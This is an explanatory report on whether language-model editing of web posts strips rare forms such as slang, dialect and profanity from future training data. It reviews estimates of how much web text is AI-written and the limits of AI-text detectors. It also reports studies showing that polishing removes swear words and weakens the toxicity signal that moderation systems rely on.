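# Does Web Text Rewritten by Language Models Erode the Rare Language Later Models Learn From?

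## How an edited sentence can reach a later model

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Chatbots and writing assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. Developers train the models on enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the public web. People now use the assistants to write and revise what they publish there, so wording that one model produced can become training text for a later model.

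*Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) argues that language models favour frequent words and constructions over rare ones, and that the effect compounds as model output returns to the training data. The rare ones include much of the swearing, slang and regional grammar that people use when they are angry, joking or among friends. Online platforms use models to find abuse in this kind of language, so a model that has learned less of it might be worse at finding that abuse. Many steps separate one harmless-looking edit from that result, and they are easiest to see by following a single comment.

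### One comment, from draft to training text

Suppose someone drafts this for a local forum: "Nah, that's a load of crap. Council were never gonna fix the bridge and youse all knew it." Before posting, the writer clicks "polish", and an AI writing assistant returns: "I find this disappointing. The council was never going to repair the bridge, and everyone here was aware of that."

Both versions are invented, but the changes are familiar. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka describes writing assistants that avoid slang, colloquial language and contractions such as "gonna" when they review a draft. The edit here keeps the facts about the bridge but removes the swear word and "youse", a plural of "you" common in parts of Ireland, Scotland, northern England and Australia. It also weakens the accusation,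 because "everyone here was aware of that" blames the other people in the thread much less directly than "youse all knew it".

When an assistant built on a language model edits a draft, it writes a whole new version. The draft becomes part of the prompt, the text the model has to continue, and the model produces the new version one word at a time, picking each from the words it rates as probable. The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) calls this conditional generation. A word from the draft stays only if the model produces it again, whereas a simple spell-checker keeps every word it doesn't flag.

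This blurs a distinction that Vanmassenhove draws between tools that help people record, polish or spread language and models that generate it. Here, LLM-edited text means text that a person drafted and a model revised, and LLM-generated text means text that a model composed from a prompt, such as a request for a complaint about a bridge. They have different effects on a corpus, the body of text on which developers train models. Suppose a forum contains 40 uses of "youse" in a million words. If someone adds a million generated words without "youse", all 40 uses remain, but at half the frequency. If models instead edit the forum's messages before they are posted, some of the 40 never appear.

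Once the comment is on a web page, a crawler, a program that finds and copies pages, may or may not copy it. The best-known public collection of such copies belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive goes back to 2008. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) describes the archive as one of the most important sources of training text since 2020, when OpenAI published its model GPT-3. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the crawl for that month contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, and that 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive.

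The archive is large, but it is still a sample. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the crawler generally takes a random selection of a site's pages, and a site owner can block it with two lines in a file called robots.txt. If the forum's owner has done so, the comment never enters this archive, edited or not. A comment that the crawler copied in 2015 keeps its original wording there, however people edit their drafts today.

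Developers then filter what they take from the archive. They remove duplicates, menus and adult pages, and often score pages for quality and for toxicity, meaning how rude, hateful or abusive the text is. The edit may even help the comment get through, because a filter that drops text with swear words would discard the original and keep the polished version. In that case, the corpus doesn't lose a "youse" because of the edit, since the filter would have removed it anyway.

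The text that passes goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next word throughout the corpus. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make the word that came next more probable.

### What a model learns from counts and neighbours

An older and simpler type of language model shows the principle by bare counting. To estimate how probable a word *w* is after a word *v*, count how often the pair occurs and divide by how often *v* occurs:

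P(*w* | *v*) = C(*v w*) / C(*v*)

Jurafsky and Martin, in the 2025 draft of their textbook, try this on a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times, followed twice by "am" and once by "do", so the estimated probability is 2/3 for "am" and 1/3 for "do". Every other word gets a probability of zero after "I", even if it would make sense there.

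If a corpus has 1,000 uses of "load of" and 50 are followed by "crap", the estimated probability of "crap" after "load of" is 5%. If assistants reword 20 of those 50 before anyone posts them, the estimate falls to 30/980, or about 3%. But if assistants reword every "load of" phrase at the same rate, including "load of rubbish" and "load of laundry", the estimate stays at 5% and is just based on fewer examples.

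Large language models spread what they learn over billions of weights instead of keeping a table of counts, and they can draw on thousands of preceding words, but training puts similar pressure on them. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* gives the penalty for each word as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a word given a probability of 50% and about 6.9 for a word given 0.1%. An unexpected "youse" therefore produces a large penalty, but the training procedure averages penalties over all the words in a batch, and "youse" seldom appears.

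Learning to predict text also teaches a model something about meaning. Jurafsky and Martin explain this with the distributional hypothesis, a 1950s theory that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. A reader who knows "hard" and sees "difficult" before the same nouns, such as "hill" and "decision", can guess that the two adjectives are close in meaning. Similarly, a model can learn that "youse" addresses several people from posts that use it where other writers put "you all". If most of those posts are quarrels, the model may also associate "youse" with quarrelling.

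### Why most forms are rare, and what they tell a reader

Word frequencies are extremely uneven. The chapter *N-gram Language Models* reports that "the" makes up about 6% of the words in its textbook and "polyphonic" about 0.00018%, a ratio of roughly 33,000 to one. The general pattern is called Zipf's law. A word's frequency is roughly a constant divided by its rank, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, and the thousandth about a thousandth as often. Linders and Louwerse (2022) remark in *Zipf's law revisited* that this is odd, since speakers are free to choose their words.

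Nobody has settled why word frequencies follow Zipf's law. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, proposes that grammar and meaning produce the pattern together. Word classes vary greatly in size, from a handful of articles to a huge number of nouns. Within each class, a word has to be specific enough to tell things apart but general enough to reuse.

A corpus has a few very common forms and a long linguistic tail of many words, constructions and ways of speaking that each occur rarely. Vanmassenhove points to the same pattern beyond vocabulary, in word endings, sentence structure and sounds.

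Losing some of the tail matters because rare forms often carry information about the writer and the occasion that common forms lack. Linguists sort much of this information into dialect and register, which Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025) define by factors outside the text in *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling*. A dialect is a variety of a language used by people of a certain background, such as a region, class or ethnic group, while a register is a variety used in a certain situation, whoever is writing. "Youse" is dialect. "Gonna" and "crap" are mostly register, because a person who uses them elsewhere would probably avoid both when writing to the council to request a repair. *Situating language register across the ages, languages, modalities, and cultural aspects* accordingly treats register as variation within one individual.

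Stance is a writer's position on a question: for, against or neutral. Both versions of the comment are against the council, so the edit keeps the stance but expresses it much less forcefully. In other cases, a softened phrase might leave a reader unsure which side the writer is on.

Human and machine moderators rely on all of this. The word "crap" is grumbling when it describes a bridge but may be abuse when it is aimed at another member. A reader who doesn't know the dialect can mistake ordinary friendliness for aggression.

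### Fewer, gone, or misunderstood

Someone who warns that language models are "erasing" a word like "youse" could mean any of three things, and people often switch between these meanings.

The mildest effect is that the word occurs less often. At the scale of modern training, that may change very little. Jurafsky and Martin report that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Counting tokens as words, a word as rare as "polyphonic" is in their book would occur some 27 million times in a corpus that size. Halving that would still leave about 13 million. But a form that occurs once in ten billion words would appear only about 1,500 times, and one particular use of it, in one dialect and one kind of argument, perhaps a handful of times. Losing half of those could make that use harder for a later model to learn.

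Saying that a form has disappeared is a stronger claim, and it must specify what the form has disappeared from. A form can be absent from a corpus by chance, since any finite corpus lacks some valid sequences. *N-gram Language Models* gives the example of a corpus that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but never "ruby slippers". A form can also be absent from what a model writes while remaining common in its training text. When developers train each new model on the output of earlier ones, forms missing from that output are also missing from the new model's training text. This can lead to model collapse, a loss of quality or diversity that begins with rare content.

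Failure to understand is a separate problem. For moderation, a model understands a form if it handles it as a competent speaker would, for example by paraphrasing the comment or telling whether it is an insult. A model can sometimes do this without earlier examples of the form. Models can process any word, because they break unfamiliar ones into smaller known pieces, down to single letters if necessary, and the rest of the comment may reveal the meaning. A model can also misunderstand a form it has seen many times. Grieve and colleagues give the example of a model trained only on American English, which would be likely to misread "boot" where a British writer means the trunk of a car. "Boot" is common in American English, so the training text would contain the word many times but lack its British sense.

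### The chain of links

The fear that rewritten web text will make later models worse at handling harmful language depends on five steps, any of which can fail even if the others hold.

1. A substantial share of the text that would have contained rare forms goes through a model before publication. The share for the web as a whole does not settle this. People who write "youse" on a forum may be the last to click "polish" or, if they worry about how they come across, the first.

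2. The model takes the rare forms out. An assistant with instructions to fix only the typos might leave "crap" and "youse" where they were.

3. The loss survives into the training corpus. The reworded comment has to get past the crawler and the filters, and the original would have had to get past them too, or the edit has cost the corpus nothing. Old crawls, with their unedited text, also have to be too small a part of the mix to make up the difference.

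4. A model trained on that corpus knows the forms less well. If enough examples remain, or if the model can work out the meaning from context, the thinner supply makes no practical difference.

5. Moderation suffers. A moderation classifier is a model that labels text as acceptable or as breaking a platform's rules, and developers often build one by training a pretrained model further on labelled examples. Those examples might supply what pretraining lacked.

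The combined effect of the first two links is the product of two rates. The first is the share *s* of relevant comments that writers run through an assistant. The second is the assistant's removal rate *r*, the share of texts containing a feature that lose it when rewritten. The number of comments with the feature falls by a fraction *s* × *r*. If writers edit 30% of comments and the removal rate is 50%, 15% of the comments that had the feature lose it. If writers edit only 3% of comments, even a removal rate of 100% would remove the feature from only 3% of those that had it.

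## How much of the web is written or edited by language models

Published estimates of how much online text comes from language models range from about 2% to about 50%. They differ mostly because some count every page in an archive, while others count only new pages, only articles, or comments on a single platform. The headline figures tend to combine LLM-generated and LLM-edited text, so "AI text" here means either.

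### Two shares from one archive

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, examined 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots made between January 2021 and July 2026. The researchers ran the text through Open Pangram, a small language model that the company Pangram trained to estimate how heavily AI has shaped a text, from 0 (fully human-written) to 1 (fully AI-generated). Pew counted pages that scored at least 0.2, which made up 10% of the July 2026 snapshot and 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

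The two shares differ mainly because a crawl includes many pages from before ChatGPT, which count towards the total but can't contain text it wrote. If 35% were right for all recent pages and older pages contained no AI text, recent pages would make up about 29% of the snapshot (0.10 / 0.35). That seems plausible, but these data can't confirm it. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and they are not a random subset. News sites and blogs probably date their pages more often than local business sites do, and they may also use AI at a different rate.

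The share of training text written or edited by language models is closer to the lower figure for a developer who trains on a whole snapshot, and closer to the higher figure for one who favours recent text, for example so that a model knows about recent events.

### A higher estimate from the same archive

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) also used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, adding a second detector, Binoculars, for English pages. They analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots and estimate that 24% of pages across all languages and 32.8% of English pages contained AI text in August 2026. Pew's figure for English pages one month earlier is less than a third as high.

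Some of the gap comes from how the two teams handled detector errors. The share of pages that a detector flags depends on three things:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Sensitivity is the fraction of AI pages that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of human pages that it flags. Pew reported the flagged share. Visokay and colleagues used both rates to estimate the true share. They estimated sensitivity from texts of known origin, and the false-positive rate mainly from crawls made before 2022. They estimated both rates separately for different languages, and also split the false-positive rate by text length and kind of site.

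This correction probably can't explain the whole gap, though. With a false-positive rate of 1%, roughly what Pew found on pages older than ChatGPT, a true share of 32.8% would produce Pew's 10% only if the detector caught about 28% of AI pages, which would make it a very poor detector. How the text was prepared may matter as much. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text and dropped pages where it was shorter than 500 characters. Pew scored all of a page's body text, so menus and footers could dilute an AI-written article. How much each choice contributes is unclear, and for now the share for English pages could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

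The two studies agree much better on where AI text is common.

| Domain | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Pew's estimate for .gov comes from about five flagged pages out of 669, so it is hard to distinguish from detector error. But both studies find far less AI text on university and government sites than on commercial ones. In Visokay and colleagues' data, this ranking remains after adjusting for language, page length and how well connected a site is.

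AI text was more common on less connected sites. They sorted sites by PageRank, which scores a site higher when many well-linked sites link to it. In the top tier, which holds a few hundred sites such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the bottom tier, which holds 90% of all sites, 27.5% of pages did. Their examples from the less connected tiers include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a French roofing contractor and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

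This could be reassuring for rare language, since a roofing contractor's home page had little swearing or dialect to begin with. But the bottom tier also includes personal sites, where people write as they speak, and these estimates don't separate personal sites from business ones.

### New sites and six common fears

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of old pages by sampling from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, which records when it first captured each page. For each of 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025, they aimed for 10,000 addresses first archived that month, with no more than one per site. They took the longest paragraph of each page, kept it if it was in English and had at least 100 words, and ran it through Pangram's commercial AI-text detector. The share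 of AI text rose from about zero before ChatGPT to roughly 35% by mid-2025.

They also tested six fears about what AI text is doing to the web. For each fear, they surveyed about 300 American adults on whether they agreed with it, chose a way to measure it, and checked whether the measure moved with the AI share from month to month. In the table, ρ is the correlation between the measure and the AI share, from −1 to 1, and *p* is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if there were no real correlation.

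| Fear | Monthly measure | ρ | *p* | Adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas shrinks | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 60.9% |
| Falsehoods spread | Share of checked claims that proved false | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75.1% |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | Share of pages with positive sentiment | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72.0% |
| Articles stop linking to sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
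| Text gets longer and emptier | How well the text compresses | −0.02 | 0.89 | 60.7% |
| Individual styles disappear | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83.0% |

(The shares published for the second question, for people who agreed, disagreed or were neutral, add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong.)

Only two of the six correlations were statistically significant. To measure similarity in meaning, Dolezal and colleagues used a model that turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The average similarity was 33% higher between AI pages (0.0701) than between other pages (0.0526). Both averages are close to zero, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, because two random web pages have little in common whoever wrote them.

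The difference in tone is much larger. The average positive sentiment score was 0.7042 for AI pages, 107% higher than the 0.3400 for the rest. The sentiment model was trained on tweets and scored only the first 500 characters of each page. More importantly, the study compared different pages rather than drafts with their edited versions. If people use AI mostly for pages that sell things, those pages would have been positive anyway.

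The last result bears most directly on rare language. 83% of people think individual styles are disappearing, and the data don't show this, but the test was too weak to settle the question.

With 33 monthly points, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.3, more than half of studies this size would fail to detect it. The 95% confidence interval around the measured 0.24 runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.54, so the data are consistent with anything from no relationship to one as strong as Dolezal and colleagues found for meaning.

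The significant results have the opposite weakness, because the AI share rose through most of the period and will correlate with anything else that rose over the same three years, whether or not one caused the other. For example, the mix of sites that the Internet Archive captures could have shifted. Consecutive months also resemble each other, so 33 of them carry less information than 33 independent observations, which makes the *p*-values too small. Dolezal and colleagues correlated the monthly levels, but correlating the month-to-month changes would have removed much of the shared trend. The direct comparisons between AI pages and other pages don't have this problem, so they are the better evidence for both findings.

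Dolezal and colleagues mention style embeddings in their results section, but their methods section and appendix describe a simpler measure of style. For each page, they listed every three-character sequence in the first 2,000 characters, then calculated how much the lists of two pages overlap. The loss of a dialect word would barely change the result. "Youse" contributes the sequences "you", "ous" and "use", and a page that contains "you", "house" and "use" already has all three. How often a sequence occurs doesn't affect the result either. Comparing individual texts before and after a rewrite is a much more sensitive way to look for changes in style.

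The filters also exclude much of the language this report is about. The study used 100-word paragraphs, so the invented comment about the bridge, at 18 words, would have been too short. Dolezal and colleagues also dropped addresses with more than three parts after the site's name, which removes ordinary Reddit threads because their addresses have five. The remaining text is mostly prose that people wrote for their own pages, and it tends to be more formal than conversation.

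### Has the growth stopped?

AI generates far less of the web's content than Europol, the EU's police agency, forecast in 2022, and one widely quoted data series suggests that growth has levelled off. Europol's report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, as Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) recounts.

For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite sampled 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, published between January 2020 and March 2026, and averaged the verdicts of three commercial detectors. It classed an article as "primarily AI-generated" when AI text made up most of it or, for one of the detectors, when the overall verdict was "AI" or "mixed". The share of these articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years. It was 49.6% in the first quarter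 of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

Visokay and colleagues report the opposite trend. In their data, the share of pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Both can be true, because Graphite measured the pages added to the web each quarter and Visokay and colleagues measured the web as a whole. If half of all new pages are AI text, AI text's share of the whole web keeps rising until it also reaches half. But a constant share of new pages shouldn't make the overall share rise almost twice as fast, unless people are also adding or replacing pages faster than before. More likely, AI text spread to articles early and other kinds of page are still catching up. Graphite's sample covers only pages whose code marks them as articles, which leaves out most shop pages, company pages and forums.

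Graphite guesses that the plateau came about because marketers stopped making more AI articles when they didn't do well in search engines. If so, the plateau is weak evidence about people who polish a comment or a post with a language model, since they don't do it for search rankings.

### Places where people swear and argue

For this question, the share of AI text in places rich in slang, dialect and abuse matters more than the share across the whole web. The usual evidence that the share differs in these places is that AI text makes up about 38% of text on Medium and Quora but under 3% on Reddit.

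These numbers come from *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), for which Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained a detector and applied it to 1.17 million Medium articles, 245,000 Quora answers and 982,000 Reddit comments. The share detected as AI-generated on Medium reached 37% in October 2024, the end of the study. Quora's share peaked at 39% in August 2023 and fell to about 20% by autumn 2024. Later papers tend to omit Quora's decline. For example, *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) cites the study for a share of roughly 40% on both platforms.

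On Reddit, the detector flagged 1.3% of comments before ChatGPT's release and between 1.9% and 3% from March 2023 to July 2024. It also flagged 1.7% of Reddit comments known to be written by people, so most of the comments it flagged may have been written by people too. The real rise was probably about one percentage point.

La Cava and colleagues studied 51 large Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. They kept only comments of at least 250 tokens, about a quarter of the total, and counted a comment as machine-written only if their method was at least 99% certain. By that strict standard, AI text peaked at 6.3% of comments in a science forum and 7.7% in a men's fashion forum. Debate communities had the least. The politics forum never went above 1.3%, and forums about suicide and mental health had hardly any.

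Their highest figure, 8.5%, came from a forum for teenagers and is suspect because the method also flagged comments posted there before ChatGPT existed. Many of those comments were repetitive and had no punctuation. La Cava and colleagues attributed them to earlier text generators, but the method flags predictable text, and people can also write repetitively. In very informal settings, a detector may be flagging human writing.

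They also found that AI comments in the debate communities contained less conflict than human ones. They attribute this to training models to avoid confrontation, but an equally plausible explanation is that people don't turn to chatbots during heated arguments.

AI-generated text had become more common by 2026, though less so on Reddit than elsewhere. In July, Pangram published data from a browser extension that scores posts as its users scroll, PPC Land reports. The extension flagged 41% of LinkedIn posts over 250 words as fully AI-generated, along with about a third of longer posts on X and a tenth of those on Reddit and Substack, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. For short LinkedIn posts, the share was 30% (Fortune, 2026). Replies on Reddit were 98% human-written, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form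 AI slop*. People who install an AI detector are not a random sample of readers, and the extension scores only what platforms put in their feeds. But the gap between LinkedIn posts and Reddit replies is far too large to result from who installed the extension.

AI use on LinkedIn may also vary by subject. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words for signs of AI writing. Politics was the topic of 1.6% of posts by the fifth of authors with the highest average scores, compared with 5.9% of posts by the fifth with the lowest.

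The places where people argue most seem to be the least affected so far. If writers put only 2% of Reddit replies through a model, and people who swear use assistants as often as everyone else, editing can remove profanity from at most about 2% of the replies that had any.

There are reasons to be cautious about this. X has plenty of politics and abuse, and a third of its longer posts were AI-generated. None of these studies measured AI use among people who write in a particular dialect. Writers also have an incentive to use more AI, at least on LinkedIn. Wu and colleagues found that when a post's AI score was 0.1 higher than the same person's other posts, it got 1.5% more reactions and comments, mostly because it was longer. If something similar holds on forums, the 2% share there may rise.

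### What detectors miss

Every figure so far depends on software that infers from a text alone how it was produced. Some detectors, like Pangram's, are models trained on many examples of human and AI writing. Others use the probabilities a language model assigns to text. Fast-DetectGPT, which La Cava and colleagues used, compares a text's probability with that of slightly altered versions. A model writes by picking probable words, so most changes to its text make it less probable. Changes to human writing are less likely to have this effect.

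The best detectors do well on long texts written entirely by a model. Graphite tested its three detectors on 6,000 articles generated by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and each missed fewer than 2% on average. They wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the articles published before ChatGPT.

Short texts are harder to classify. In tests by Dolezal and colleagues on passages of 11 to 50 words, Binoculars caught 96.6% of AI texts but also flagged 17.9% of human ones. Suppose a forum has 1,000 comments of that length and 20 of them are AI text. At those rates, the detector would catch about 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 175 of the other 980. About 90% of the flags would be wrong, and counting flags would put the forum's share of AI text at 19% instead of 2%.

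Pangram's commercial detector did much better in the same tests, with perfect accuracy on texts longer than 50 words. But each length range had only 20 AI texts and 20 human texts, and a detector that misses 14% of AI texts would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20.

The averages also don't show how often detectors disagree about individual pages, even when the same company makes both. Pew ran 62,370 pages through Open Pangram and the commercial version, and the two agreed on 96% of them. Because most pages are human-written, two detectors that flagged pages at random at the same rates would agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61 out of a possible 1. If the two flagged similar numbers of pages, a page flagged by one had only about a 60% chance of being flagged by the other.

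Pangram's detectors produced nearly all the recent figures, including those from Pew, Dolezal and colleagues, the browser data and the LinkedIn study. Graphite used them alongside other detectors, as did Visokay and colleagues. If Pangram has a blind spot, most of the estimates share it, and their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

Detectors may well miss light editing. An assistant that fixes the typos in a paragraph and replaces one rude word leaves almost all of the writer's wording in place, so a detector has little to find. Most of the accuracy tests don't cover this case. Graphite's test set contained only articles that a model had written from a summary, and its researchers say they didn't test drafts that mix human and AI writing. Sun and colleagues did include polished texts, but their prompt asked the model to make each one more conversational, concise and engaging, which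 is closer to a full rewrite. Open Pangram was built to handle intermediate cases, and Wu and colleagues cite an accuracy of 90% for telling human, AI-edited and AI-generated text apart. Mislabeling one text in ten is tolerable when half the texts are AI-written, but it is a serious problem when the true share of edited comments might be 2%.

Detectors disagree on how many of Graphite's articles belong in this middle category. Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9% of them, while GPTZero labelled 6.4% as mixed. Both figures seem low given how people use these tools, so the detectors probably classify most mixed texts as entirely human or entirely AI-generated.

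Detectors make two mistakes that matter for rare language. They give a full rewrite of somebody's angry draft the same label as an article that a model composed from nothing, although only the rewrite replaces words that a person would otherwise have published. They will also usually label a text as human-written if a model only changed "youse" to "you all". Scoring whole pages makes this second mistake worse, because a thread in which an assistant rewrote or edited five of fifty comments would most likely count as human-written.

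## What rewriting does to profanity and hostility

Researchers who run the assistant themselves have both the draft and the rewritten version, so they avoid the problems of detection software. Two recent studies did this for offensive language, and both found that models often remove slurs and swear words without being asked. But the rate varies so much between models and requests that no single figure applies to AI editing in general.

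### Paraphrasing slurs

Earlier research mostly asked models to clean up offensive text. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) tested what a model does when the request doesn't mention offensiveness. They collected 599 expressions from dictionaries, with an emphasis on racist, homophobic, transphobic and misogynistic slurs, and found 23,347 sentences containing them in a corpus of English web pages. They then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to "paraphrase the following sentence", three times per sentence. The model refused 232 of the 70,041 requests.

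Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics rated a sample of originals and paraphrases, without knowing which was which, on a four-step scale: formal or polite (1), informal (2), derogatory or insulting (3), and taboo, meaning profane or obscene (4). On average, paraphrasing lowered the ratings of taboo sentences by 1.7 steps, derogatory ones by 0.87 and informal ones by 0.38, and raised those of formal sentences by 0.16.

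Only 15.6% of taboo sentences were still taboo after paraphrasing, and 51.6% became informal. These figures and the average of −1.7 imply that about a sixth became formal or polite, so roughly two thirds ended up neither taboo nor derogatory.

Some of this movement would occur even if the paraphrases changed nothing. Taboo and formal are the two ends of the scale, so inconsistent labelling can only move sentences in those categories towards the middle. But inconsistency alone would produce about as many moves from informal to taboo as from taboo to informal. Ferrara and colleagues ran a statistical test and found that the actual moves were far too lopsided for that.

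Asking for a paraphrase probably causes some of the softening too, because a paraphrase has to use different words and an equally offensive synonym isn't always available.

One of the published examples opens with a homophobic slur as a greeting and then asks a sincere question about HIV, so the writer probably didn't mean it as abuse. All three paraphrases dropped the slur, although one kept the writer's vulgar phrase for oral sex. Losing sentences like this could matter for moderation, because they show that people also use the word without hostility.

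### How often assistants delete swear words

Few people ask an assistant to paraphrase a post before they publish it. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) used requests closer to what people type. Their test suite, MEZZO, measures how much a reader can still tell about a writer's mood and manners after a model polishes the message.

The researchers took 33,841 English messages from public datasets in which people had already rated the originals for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. The toxicity ratings come from Civil Comments, an archive of comments on news articles, where a comment's score is the share of raters who called it toxic.

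Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B polished the messages. These are small models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, compared with 405 billion in the largest Llama 3.1. The main request was "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." Three of the models also received requests to fix only the grammar, to make the message more professional, and to polish it while keeping its exact tone.

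As a control, Chen and Chen translated every message into German and back with ordinary translation software. This changes many words without any instruction to improve the writing. If polishing removes more hostility than back-translation does, rewording alone can't explain the difference.

With the main request, Llama-3.1-8B removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it, and Qwen3-14B removed it from 26%. Llama also removed repeated punctuation from 84% of messages, exclamation marks from 71%, and stretched words such as "soooo" from 55%. It removed first-person pronouns from only 5%, so it wasn't deleting words at random.

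These rates count a message only if the rewrite removed all of its profanity. A comment that goes from three swear words to one doesn't count, so the share of individual swear words removed could be higher.

Editing could take the profanity out of at most about 2% of the Reddit replies that had any, by the earlier estimate. With the removal rates of 26% to 82%, that share would be about 0.5% to 1.6%. If writers polished 30% of replies instead of 2%, the share would be 8% to 25%.

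### What a reader can still tell

A message can lose its swear words and still be obviously hostile. To measure how much hostility comes through, Chen and Chen trained a "receiver", a small language model that reads a message and estimates its toxicity. They trained it on original messages, then had it read both the originals and the polished versions. Their measure, retention, compares how well it did on each:

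retention = corr(reading of polished text, *s*) / corr(reading of original text, *s*)

Here *s* is the toxicity rating that human raters gave the original message, and "corr" is a rank correlation. It is 1 if the receiver ranks the messages in the same order as the raters did, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.830 on the originals and 0.345 after Llama polished them, so retention was 0.345 / 0.830, or 42%.

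| Text the receiver read | Words changed | Correlation with human ratings | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.830 | 100% |
| Polished by Qwen3-14B | 10% | 0.783 | 94% |
| Translated into German and back | 21% | 0.760 | 92% |
| Polished by Qwen3-8B | 13% | 0.747 | 90% |
| Polished by Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 0.629 | 76% |
| Polished by Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 0.345 | 42% |

(The second column counts tokens and averages over all the datasets.)

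Chen and Chen find that across all models and requests, toxicity retention falls by an average of 9.7 percentage points for each additional 10% of a message that changes, compared with less than one point for irony or topic. Which words change also matters a lot. Back-translation changed twice as much text as Qwen3-14B did but kept almost the same share of the toxicity signal.

Most of the loss is in the most hostile comments. After Llama's polishing, the receiver's readings fell by 1.88 standard deviations for the most toxic fifth of comments, but by only 0.16 for the least toxic fifth. This is why the effect is compared to dynamic range compression, in which sound engineers turn down the loud parts of a recording and leave the quiet parts alone. In one case, Llama turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

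### Can a reader adapt?

A low score on polished text could have two causes. One is what Chen and Chen call a shift, where an assistant makes every comment milder by the same amount. Furious comments would become irritated, and irritated ones would become neutral. A reader who knew this could infer the original tone.

But suppose one member of the forum writes that the council's bridge plan is "a load of crap", another writes that it's "a bit of a letdown", and the assistant turns both into "I find this disappointing". No reader can tell from that sentence which writer was angrier, however well they know the assistant. This is a collapse, in the sense that different messages become nearly the same text. (It is unrelated to model collapse.)

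To separate shift from collapse, Chen and Chen trained a new receiver on polished messages paired with the human ratings of the originals. Polishing by Llama had lowered the correlation from 0.830 to 0.345, and retraining raised it to 0.533, recovering 39% of the loss. They count this 39% as shift and the other 61% as collapse.

The 61% is best read as an upper limit, because the retrained receiver was a small model with at most 4,000 training examples. A better model with more examples might detect traces it missed. But the collapse is probably real for many messages, since the receiver's readings for the three most toxic fifths of comments were almost indistinguishable after polishing.

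Telling a model about the polishing didn't help much either. In a second test, Qwen3-14B rated the messages without any special training. Its ratings had a correlation with the human ratings of 0.52 on the originals and 0.19 on Llama's versions. When the model was told that an AI had polished the message and was asked about the original writer, the second figure rose only to 0.21. However, models without special training are mediocre judges of offensiveness. Six open models that Ferrara and colleagues tested agreed with their experts on only 35% to 52% of sentences.

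A later model that trains on polished web text lacks information the retrained receiver had. Web comments don't come with ratings of their original drafts, so the model has no way to learn that "I find this disappointing" sometimes started out as swearing.

### Which hostile writers a ranking misses

Platforms often have too many comments to review, so they may use a model to rank them by toxicity and start at the top. Chen and Chen simulated such a ranking in which a random half of the writers had polished their comments with Llama. Among writers whose original comments were in the most toxic tenth, the ranking model put 73% of those who hadn't polished in its own top tenth, but only 6% of those who had.

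Picking a tenth of all comments at random would find 10% of the polished hostile ones. The ranking put a smaller share of them near the top, because unpolished hostile comments took most of the places. Still, the ranking as a whole looked hardly worse when half of the writers polished. Its quality at the top, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.89 with no polishing to 0.85. It was 0.68 when everyone polished.

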